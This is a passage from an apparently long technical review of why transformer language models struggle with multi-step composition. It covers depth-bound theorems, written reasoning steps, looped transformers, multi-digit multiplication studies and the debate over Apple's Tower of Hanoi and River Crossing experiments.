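where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small decoder can do it. The proof extends the game with Faye and Xavier to a line of players, one for each timetable. After each layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of alternative timetables that would have produced exactly the same messages. If enough alternatives remain after the last layer, some of them require different answers, and the network can't tell them apart.

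The bound takes effect only for extremely long prompts. With two layers, the exponent is 1/256. For layers the size of GPT-2's, Hdp is 12,288, so the prompt would need about 10^1,047 tokens. The theorem is important because it shows that a model with one layer too few can need much larger layers as prompts grow, but it doesn't predict an error on any prompt that someone could write.

Other limits concern chains that grow with the prompt. They rely on the fact that transformers with a fixed number of layers and no written steps cannot compute anything outside the class TC⁰. This class consists of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth that can widen for longer inputs and whose gates can compute majorities. Following any fixed number of hops, such as eight, is within TC⁰, so these limits do not rule it out.

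Peng and colleagues give a related argument about memory. A computer can simulate a fixed number of transformer layers with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt's length, because it can recompute intermediate values instead of storing them. Most theorists believe that this is too little memory to decide whether one point leads to another in an arbitrary network of one-way links. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem at every size in one forward pass. Under similar assumptions, the same is true of evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit. Peng and colleagues note that the difficulty begins only when the required depth exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length.

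These assumptions are still unproved, as far as published results show. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science up to 7 October 2026. Some are about computing with logarithmic memory, but none of the titles refers to this memory question or to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture.

### Written steps instead of layers

In the game, Faye has to send her message before she knows which item matters. A model that writes out its steps avoids this problem. Once it has written "Helen", its next forward pass starts from Helen, and a single layer is enough to find her profession. Chen and colleagues proved that a small one-layer transformer can complete the train journey by writing down the station after each leg. They were the first to prove, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that written steps help transformers.

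Writing out the steps takes roughly one token per operation. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to follow k hops, unless it is very wide. Under Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the amount of writing must also grow with the number of functions. A one-layer network therefore can't double the number of hops it covers with each token it writes. For 1,000 hops, a network with 11 layers can answer in one forward pass, whereas a one-layer network has to write at least 1,000 tokens, with a forward pass for each.

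A network with several layers can cover more than one hop between tokens. Sanford and colleagues do not establish exactly how many written steps each extra layer could save.

### What the theorems imply for real models

These theorems don't explain why current language models fail on chains of two or five facts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers. By the doubling formula, that is enough for more than two billion hops, far more than a prompt could hold. If such a model fails on a short chain in its prompt, it must be because training didn't produce the right weights.

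Peng and colleagues present what they call anecdotal examples of language models making mistakes on small composition problems. Chen and colleagues regard their theorem as a theoretical justification for experiments in which transformers did worse on deeper tasks. But those experiments used short prompts and networks with many layers, far outside the range where the theorems imply any errors. The theorems also rule out only networks that answer every possible question correctly, including questions about completely random functions, so a network could fall short of that standard and still be right about nearly everything people ask.

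The theorems also assume that each position can perform any calculation, however complicated, on the information it has received. In the game, Grace can encode her message in any way she likes, while a real attention layer can send only weighted sums. Peng and colleagues therefore expect such bounds to overestimate what transformers can do, often by a wide margin.

Petersen, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2026), in *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?*, show how much training can matter. They trained three-layer networks to answer questions about a graph of facts about films. A network that could attend to any item, and received the links between items as adjustable biases on its attention, answered 12.9% of three-hop questions correctly. One that could attend only to directly linked items answered 85.4% correctly. This restriction makes doubling impossible,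 because no position can attend past its neighbours, but it probably helped because the network no longer had to learn which items to attend to.

Petersen and colleagues also claim that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of hops even when attention is unrestricted. Sanford and colleagues' construction contradicts this. The claim is correct only when each layer can pass information along no more than one link.

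### Do trained models use more layers for longer chains?

A model with enough layers may still not use them. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that two studies from 2025 found little sign that models make more use of their layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of a model's layers contributes much less than the first, and they saw no evidence that later layers combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions. Hu and colleagues found no systematic difference in depth use between easy and hard tasks.

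Curth and colleagues suspected that these studies had measured difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They used CLUTRR's family stories, with two to ten relations and no irrelevant facts. Every story ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model had to supply the relation as its next token. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters.

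One test converted the model's internal state after each layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the right answers began to emerge several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also answered poorly at every length.

The second test traced how information moved between words. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, which changed the model's answer. They then restored the original internal state at a single word and layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information about a relation generally began spreading to later words at an earlier layer. The models therefore seem to use more layers to combine relations when a story contains more of them, though Curth and colleagues call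 the evidence from pretrained models limited.

The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, using 1,000 stories. When they adjusted all the weights, the models used more of their layers overall, and answers to longer stories emerged later. When they made only small adjustments to the attention weights, answers emerged at about the same layer regardless of story length, although the models still used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

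The models that used more of their layers did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than those in training. The lightly adjusted models did not lose accuracy on these stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model which already uses all its layers on familiar lengths has no spare layers for longer ones. However, the longer stories still had only three generations, so a higher proportion of their relations were between brothers and sisters. These relations usually leave the answer unchanged, so a model can often skip them. Success on the longest stories is therefore weak evidence of deeper composition.

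### Repeating the same layers

A network that runs out of layers can use the same layers again. A looped (or depth-recurrent) transformer passes its internal state through a block of layers and feeds the result back into the same block. Ten repetitions of a two-layer block give 20 layers of serial computation with the weights of two. The number of repetitions can grow with the problem, so the limits for a fixed number of layers no longer apply. If a second lookup comes too late in one pass through the layers, the next pass gives the network another chance to complete it. Since every repetition uses the same weights, a rule that works for one step might also keep working at depths that were absent from training.

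Hung-Hsuan Chen tested this last possibility on three tasks in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), using a single repeated layer with under a million parameters. Chen varied the number of repetitions during training and gave feedback only on the final answer. In the first task, the network had to decide whether a path led from one point in a graph to another. Each repetition could carry information across only one link. After training on paths of one to five links, the network was perfect or nearly perfect on paths of up to eight, provided it had at least as many repetitions as links. With one repetition too few, its accuracy was at chance. An ordinary transformer scored 77% at six links and was at chance by eight.

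With 128 numbers per position, the looped network failed on ten-link paths however many repetitions it had. Widening it to 256 raised its accuracy to 84%, so the number of repetitions was not the only limit. Training the wider network with feedback after every repetition, a standard method for such networks, reduced its accuracy to chance. The same method also produced a network that was 65% accurate on 12-link paths after one repetition, when information could have crossed at most one link. Chen concludes that early feedback rewards shortcuts, such as judging by how densely connected the graph is.

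The second task was to evaluate nested true-or-false expressions. The network trained on expressions up to 8 levels deep and remained over 90% accurate at 14 levels.

In the third task, the network read shuffled sentences about parents and children, mixed with irrelevant ones, and judged whether a stated relation was correct. It trained on chains of two to five relations. On five-relation chains, its accuracy rose from 70% with one repetition to 82% with 12. It scored at least 66% on chains of six and seven, but its accuracy was close to chance by nine. Running it for 16 to 20 repetitions made no difference.

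The network therefore had enough steps for the longer text chains but didn't use them correctly. Chen attributes the decline to errors that accumulate as the network moves from one person to the next. But the network also became less reliable per relation once the chains were longer than those in training. With an allowance for lucky guesses on a yes-or-no question, 82% accuracy at five relations corresponds to about 91% reliability per relation. If that rate had held, accuracy would have been 76% at seven relations and 72% at nine, well above the actual results.

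Looping also gave no clear advantage over ordinary layers on the logic and text tasks. Chen's network came within two percentage points of ordinary transformers with four to six times as many parameters.

Other work is more encouraging. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies networks trained from scratch that must recall facts from their weights. Ordinary transformers struggled to combine facts that had never been part of a combination in training, but looped ones could. Looped networks could also follow chains longer than those in training when run for more repetitions. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a network whose reach triples with each repetition, so five repetitions can connect points 243 links apart. The paper also gives the first guarantees of how far such a network can go beyond its training depth.

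Both papers also examine overthinking, in which repetitions beyond some point make the predictions worse. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, overthinking limited how well the networks handled very deep chains. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) traces the problem to earlier recurrent networks, where Bansal and colleagues reduced it in 2022 by supplying the original input again at each repetition.

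Some newer designs push the network towards a state that stops changing. This suits questions with one final answer, but not tasks that require continual updating. The LSTM-UT study used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change by the same rule at each tick. On this task, a design that used only the stabilising part of the approach continued to work up to 60 steps in every training run.

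Enough repetitions don't guarantee that a network can use its own intermediate results. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that answered all its two-hop training questions correctly but was much less reliable on new ones. A late second lookup did not explain the errors, because the bridge entity was already present before the second repetition and the block had learned to recall each individual fact in one repetition. The study therefore tested whether the network does better when the bridge more closely resembles an ordinary input word, and it proposes feeding word representations back into the loop alongside the internal state.

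Models may also use shortcuts to reach correct answers on long chains. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) compares two looped designs on repeated arithmetic, composed functions and chains of facts. Success on longer problems depended on the task, and both designs sometimes reached correct answers without consistently representing the intermediate results.

Developers have begun to build larger looped models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, made looping part of large-scale language model training. According to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), several groups have released models with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. Some of these models pass only the internal state from one repetition to the next, while others also reread the original input each time. Researchers still know little about what happens to the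 internal state as these models repeat their layers.

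## Multi-digit multiplication

Much of the belief that language models fail at deep composition goes back to *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), whose best-known task is long multiplication. Language models of the time could already do the individual steps, such as multiplying two digits, but GPT-4 got almost every product of two four-digit numbers wrong.

### Multiplication as a graph

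To work out 47 × 36 on paper, one multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282 and by 30 to get 1,410, then adds these partial products to get 1,692. Dziri and colleagues draw such a procedure as a computation graph, where each value is a point and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it.

| Layer | Values | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 7, 3, 6 | The digits in the question |
| 1 | 42, 24, 21, 12 | 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 3, 4 × 3 |
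| 2 | 2 and 4, 1 and 2 | 42 and 21, each split into a digit to write and a digit to carry |
| 3 | 28, 14 | 24 + 4, 12 + 2 |
| 4 | 282, 1,410 | The written digits joined up, with the second number shifted one place |
| 5 | 1,692 | 282 + 1,410 |

The depth of the graph is the length of its longest path from a digit in the question to the answer, which is five here. Width should reflect how many values a solver has to hold at once. Dziri and colleagues define it as the most common shortest distance from an input digit to a value. In this graph that distance is two, and six values share it (the four in layer 2, plus 28 and 14). The count of six seems closer to what they want to measure than the distance of two. They also use average parallelism, the number of values divided by the depth, which is 17/5, or 3.4.

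The computation graph depends on the procedure used. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes rounding and then correcting, which turns 47 × 36 into 50 × 36 − 3 × 36, or 1,800 − 108. The depth of five is therefore a property of the schoolbook method, not of the problem itself. Dziri and colleagues also note that transformers can in principle express every task in their study.

Using longer numbers doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 single-digit products, compared with four for two two-digit numbers. The carries also run through more columns, and the answer is longer.

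### The experiments of 2023

Between January and May 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two open models, FlanT5 and LLaMA, on multiplication and two other tasks. One was logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and owns which pet. In the other, the model picks numbers from a list to get the highest sum without picking two that are next to each other. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, it should pick 3 and 5. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew.

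*Faith and fate* (Dziri, 2023) reports that GPT-4 was 59% accurate when multiplying three-digit numbers and 4% accurate with four-digit numbers. Examples with every step written out raised its accuracy on three-digit numbers to 92%, but accuracy on the largest problems stayed near zero.

To test whether the models had simply lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering sizes up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones, so it had acquired systematicity but not productivity, in the terms used for SCAN and COGS. Another version learned to write out every step on problems of up to 3 × 2 digits, but it also failed on larger ones. Training for much longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without steps, made no difference.

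### Matching stored pieces of the graph

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models recognise pieces of the computation from training and string them together, without running the procedure at all. They call this subgraph matching. The piece that leads to 282, for example, is the whole of 47 × 6, which could have appeared in training as part of 47 × 86.

To test this, they counted how often such pieces occurred in the training data, and found that the pieces behind correct answers occurred significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. The models also picked up shortcuts. They often got the last digit of a product right in answers that were otherwise wrong, and that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. The fine-tuned GPT-3 had not practised 4 × 2-digit problems with written steps. When it answered them correctly, 82% of its solutions contained a mistake in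 the steps, so those answers can't have come entirely from the written procedure.

The count of pieces is weaker evidence because it is only a correlation. A problem with several zeros shares more pieces with other problems, but it is also easier. Dziri and colleagues could not inspect GPT-3's internal computations. They also observed that most wrong values deep in the graph followed from earlier mistakes, and took this as a sign that models can't put steps together. But one mistake spoils every later value that depends on it, so a solver that used the right procedure and made occasional mistakes would produce the same pattern.

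Later work suggests that memorisation matters less in larger models. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) had Qwen2.5 models answer multiplications up to 99 × 99 immediately. The correlation between accuracy and frequency in a large collection of web text was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest. Part of this drop occurs because the largest model made so few mistakes that its accuracy varied little. But the larger models' errors also look more like slips in a procedure. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 34 × 29 as 1,006 instead of 986, as if it had carried wrongly.

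Partial patterns still appear in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this parity pattern.

### The theorem on growing errors

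Dziri and colleagues also proved that accuracy must fall as problems grow, under certain premises. Their proof about depth assumes that a solver applies the same step n times, each time to the previous result, as when one multiplies a long number by a single digit and carries from column to column. It assumes that a step applied to a correct value goes wrong with a fixed probability ε, however long the problem is. And it assumes that a step applied to a wrong value gets back to the correct one with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

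sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

The first term covers runs that were right and stayed right, and the second covers runs that recovered. As n grows, the bound falls exponentially towards c/(c + ε). If c is zero, the bound is (1 − ε)ⁿ, the usual formula for compounding errors. With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.01%, the chance of success on a very long problem is at most about 1%.

The premise that recovery is rare does not hold for a solver that checks its work. For example, 36 is divisible by nine, so the digits of the product 47 × 36 must add up to a multiple of nine. The digits of 1,592 add up to 17, so a solver that gets this answer can detect the error and go back. If the solver repairs half of its wrong values at each step, c is 50% and the limit rises from 1% to 98%, even though the error rate is unchanged.

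The proof about width assumes n separate computations, such as the partial products, each of which independently goes wrong with probability ε. It also assumes that the solver combines the results perfectly and that two errors rarely cancel out. Under these assumptions, the chance of a correct answer falls roughly as (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof allows only one attempt at each computation, so it doesn't cover a solver that checks the total and starts again.

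Neither proof uses any fact about transformers, and both would also apply to a person who never goes back to correct mistakes. Dziri and colleagues argue that transformers rarely recover from mistakes because they choose one word at a time without an overall view. That assumption may have been fair for the models of 2023, but the proofs don't establish it.

The assumption that errors are independent is also only partly realistic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Errors in borderline carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, were largely independent of one another. But the models also misaligned the two numbers, which spoils the whole answer at once and often depends on how a model splits digits into tokens. As a result, models sometimes did better on longer numbers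 than on shorter ones.

### Learning to multiply without written steps

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, published a year after *Faith and Fate*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a very small model with 12 layers, to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing any steps. They first trained it to write the partial products before the answer. For 12 × 34 it wrote 48 and 360, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. They then deleted the first few tokens of these steps from the training examples, trained the model further, and repeated this until only the question and the answer were left.

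| Model | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering immediately | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, writing steps | 77% | 44% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, trained to write steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Memorisation can't explain the result in the last row, because the training set for each size had 808,000 problems and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. At 11 × 11 digits the method no longer worked fully, though a model that still wrote some of the steps scored over 70%. Deng and colleagues showed that a small network can learn the whole procedure for a given size, but they trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so they did not test whether it can extend the procedure to larger numbers.

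*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines why training on answers alone fails. Working out 47 × 36 column by column helps illustrate its explanation. The units column is 7 × 6 = 42, so one writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column is 7 × 3 + 4 × 6 + 4 = 49, so one writes 9 and carries 4. The hundreds column is 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, which completes the answer, 1692. With longer numbers, the middle columns add up the most digit products, using digits from across both numbers, and also depend on the carry from all the columns to their right.

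Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 80,800 four-digit multiplication problems. When trained on answers alone, it soon learned the first two digits and the last, and later the third, but never the four in the middle. It got about 81% of the digits right but at most about 1% of the complete products. A 12-layer network did no better. When they instead included written intermediate steps in the training and gradually removed them, the two-layer network answered every test problem correctly. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer collected the results needed for the next digit of the answer.

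They then tried a more direct remedy, training a new two-layer network on answers alone but also requiring it to predict the column total at each digit (42, 49 and 16 in the example). It reached 99% accuracy. Two layers were therefore enough, but ordinary training lacked a signal that led the network to the right intermediate values.

In Deng and colleagues' comparison, MathGLM, a family of models trained on arithmetic, correctly answered 80% of 4 × 4-digit problems with 100 million parameters and 95% with 2 billion, without writing out intermediate steps. Bai and colleagues' claim that scaling does not help is therefore too strong. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that the long-range dependencies come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring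 cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the model to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network that could multiply single digits and add the right number of zeros, yet scored 0% on multi-digit problems. Its format required it to add as many as nine numbers in a single step. The paper attributes the failure to the number of layers, but Bai and colleagues' network combined 16 digit products with only two layers, so the format may matter more.

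### Reasoning models without a calculator

Reasoning models, which can choose and revisit their own steps, multiply much larger numbers than GPT-4 could. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Deng said that OpenAI's o1 struggled beyond nine digits, while GPT-4o struggled even with four. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was always right up to 6 × 6 digits and almost always wrong above 12 × 12. R1's exact limit is uncertain, though, because *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it correctly answered only 4 of 30 multiplications of five-digit numbers, while o1 answered all 30 correctly.

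By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were solving every problem in *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test with problems of up to nine digits, each repeated five times. A year earlier, according to *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, average accuracy across the models tested was 66% at four digits, 24% at six and 10% at seven. It was 0% at nine digits, but the answer key for that problem had a rounding error, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong. The test has only one problem of each size, and the largest is 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, whose answer models may have seen in training.

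The improvement depends heavily on written reasoning. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right at its maximum reasoning setting and 14.2% at its minimum. Dziri and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step solutions could not overcome the difficulty no longer holds. Their observation that models soon fail when they answer immediately has held up better, although the failures now start at larger numbers. Sato found that GPT-5.2, told to give only the answer, was right on every product of numbers up to 126 but then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

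The 2023 finding that practice on small numbers doesn't carry over to larger ones also still holds for models fine-tuned that way. It is hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know which sizes were in their training data. One alternative is to keep the procedure and change the number system. In base 7, for instance, 4 × 5 is written 26, meaning two sevens and six. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each problem. R1-7B, a small relative of DeepSeek-R1, failed in all 32 attempts on 6% of three-digit multiplications in base 7 and 74% of four-digit ones.

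Compounding errors could produce this apparently sudden limit. If all problems of a given size are equally hard, 6% unsolved after 32 attempts means a success rate of about 8% per attempt. This corresponds to 76% accuracy on each of the nine single-digit products in a three-digit problem. At the same accuracy, a four-digit problem, which has 16 products, would be solved in about 1% of attempts, and roughly two-thirds of such problems would remain unsolved after 32.

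## Tower of Hanoi and other long procedures

A longer multiplication has more digit products, more carries and a longer answer, so when a model fails, it is hard to tell which of these caused the failure. A larger Tower of Hanoi puzzle just needs more moves of the same kind. In June 2025, researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three similar ones to argue that reasoning models break down beyond a certain complexity. The dispute that followed was largely about whether the models failed because they could not reason or because they could not carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

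### Why n disks need 2^n − 1 moves

The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Three disks take at least seven moves. The largest cannot go to the third peg until the other two are both on the middle peg, which takes three moves. Moving the largest takes one, and putting the other two back on top of it takes another three. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then by the same argument T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. Since T(1) = 1, T(n) = 2^n − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 8 disks take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575.

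The Tower of Hanoi is a better test of long, accurate execution than of deep composition. Researchers usually count every move as one level of depth, because each starts from the position that the previous one left, but the moves follow a simple rule. On odd-numbered moves, the smallest disk moves to the next peg, cycling through the three pegs in a fixed order. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A solver can also work out which disk moves from the number of the move. For example, 12 can be halved twice before it becomes odd, so move 12 shifts the third-smallest disk.

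### Apple's four puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

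The study compared matched pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its written reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the standard model DeepSeek-V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model related to R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move and counted an attempt as failed if any move was illegal.

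On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, with shorter outputs. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude with reasoning solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and R1's accuracy fell from 18% at eight disks to zero at nine. In the other puzzles, they failed on much shorter solutions, at 24 moves in Checker Jumping and 11 in River Crossing.

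Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens the models used for reasoning. The count rose with puzzle size until about the point of collapse and then fell, although the models mostly had plenty of their token allowance left. The fall was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude.

When the models were given an algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them. But the algorithms were not easy to follow. The one for Tower of Hanoi is recursive, so a solver has to keep track of its place in as many nested procedures as there are disks. The one for Checker Jumping tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so the model still has to search for the solution.

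### Were the answers too long?

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment. Lawsen ran its experiments but credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. A later version corrects mistakes in the first, including a wrong assumption about how much the models had to write. Lawsen calls the experiments preliminary and says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The comment's main objections don't depend on those experiments, and other researchers have tested some of them.

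One objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit leaves enough space for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models' accuracy had already collapsed by nine disks, where the list of moves needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early by choice, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

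Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models usually went wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that chose to stop early would instead have left a short list of correct moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had last reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

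Output limits are therefore not the main explanation. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the puzzle's structure makes it difficult. But one mistake still ruined a whole run, so a small chance of error at each move would also fit their results.

Random word choice does not explain why models fail on long answers, though this has also been suggested because longer answers give more chances for an unlucky choice. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from R1, it collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks. A model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most likely word.

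### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen's most damaging objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The puzzles with six or more pairs of actors and agents used a boat for three people and had no solution, but the study scored models zero for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say larger numbers need a bigger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle, and that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward anyway.

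Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, and it also did poorly with four pairs.

A boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy at any size, because whole pairs can travel together. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, the solution is much shorter, but few sequences of crossings work, so the model has to search. River Crossing is therefore mainly a test of search, and the early failures in Apple's study are weak evidence of how well models handle long sequences of steps.

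### Programs and move counts

Lawsen also asked models for a Lua program that prints the 32,767 moves needed to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Lawsen reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that running one does not test a model's own ability to carry out steps.

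These positions are compatible. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle with three disks or 15, so writing the program gets no harder as the solution gets longer. Success at writing it suggests that the models know the method, so their likely weakness is carrying it out.

Programs help on other tasks too. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of algorithmic problem, including Tower of Hanoi, and sized each problem so that the answer fit within the model's output limit. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by about 17%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano fell by 44%.

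Another objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but requires almost no decision at each one, whereas Blocks World offers many choices. Lawsen adds that the Blocks World instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any valid one, even though the scoring accepted any valid solution.

Shojaee and colleagues largely agree that move counts are not a good way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles. The models they tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took around 100 moves, but failed at River Crossing puzzles that took around ten moves. They suspect that the training data contained fewer examples of River Crossing, and say that they use move counts mainly to compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

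Later studies still find that model performance collapses on Tower of Hanoi. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 on nine puzzles, and attributes their failures to losing track of the puzzle's state as errors compound. Developers have since released considerably stronger models.

### Giving models the plan

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's study had the right plan, since they followed it for many moves before going wrong. To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total is 12 after the first turn and −18 after the second.

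All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without written steps, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task requires no knowledge beyond the list.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as a run went on. To separate self-conditioning from the effect of a longer text, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and set the share that were wrong. At turn 100, they scored whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

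Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell steadily, even in these models. Sinha and colleagues explain that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

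Writing out their reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards right answers instead of likely ones. Another is that these models work out each turn afresh; their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that did not reason this way, deleting the earlier turns also helped.

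Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where a model can recover from a mistake. It cannot cause the first mistake in a list of moves, and a Tower of Hanoi attempt fails at the first illegal move.

In practical work, mistakes also spread because a step that builds on a wrong result usually goes wrong too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines runs of 20 to 200 steps by AI agents, which carry out tasks such as programming with little supervision. After one wrong step, the next was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Much of this increase comes from inherited errors, which Sinha and colleagues' scoring excludes.

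Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six words without written steps, but with reasoning, models handled far longer lists.

| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

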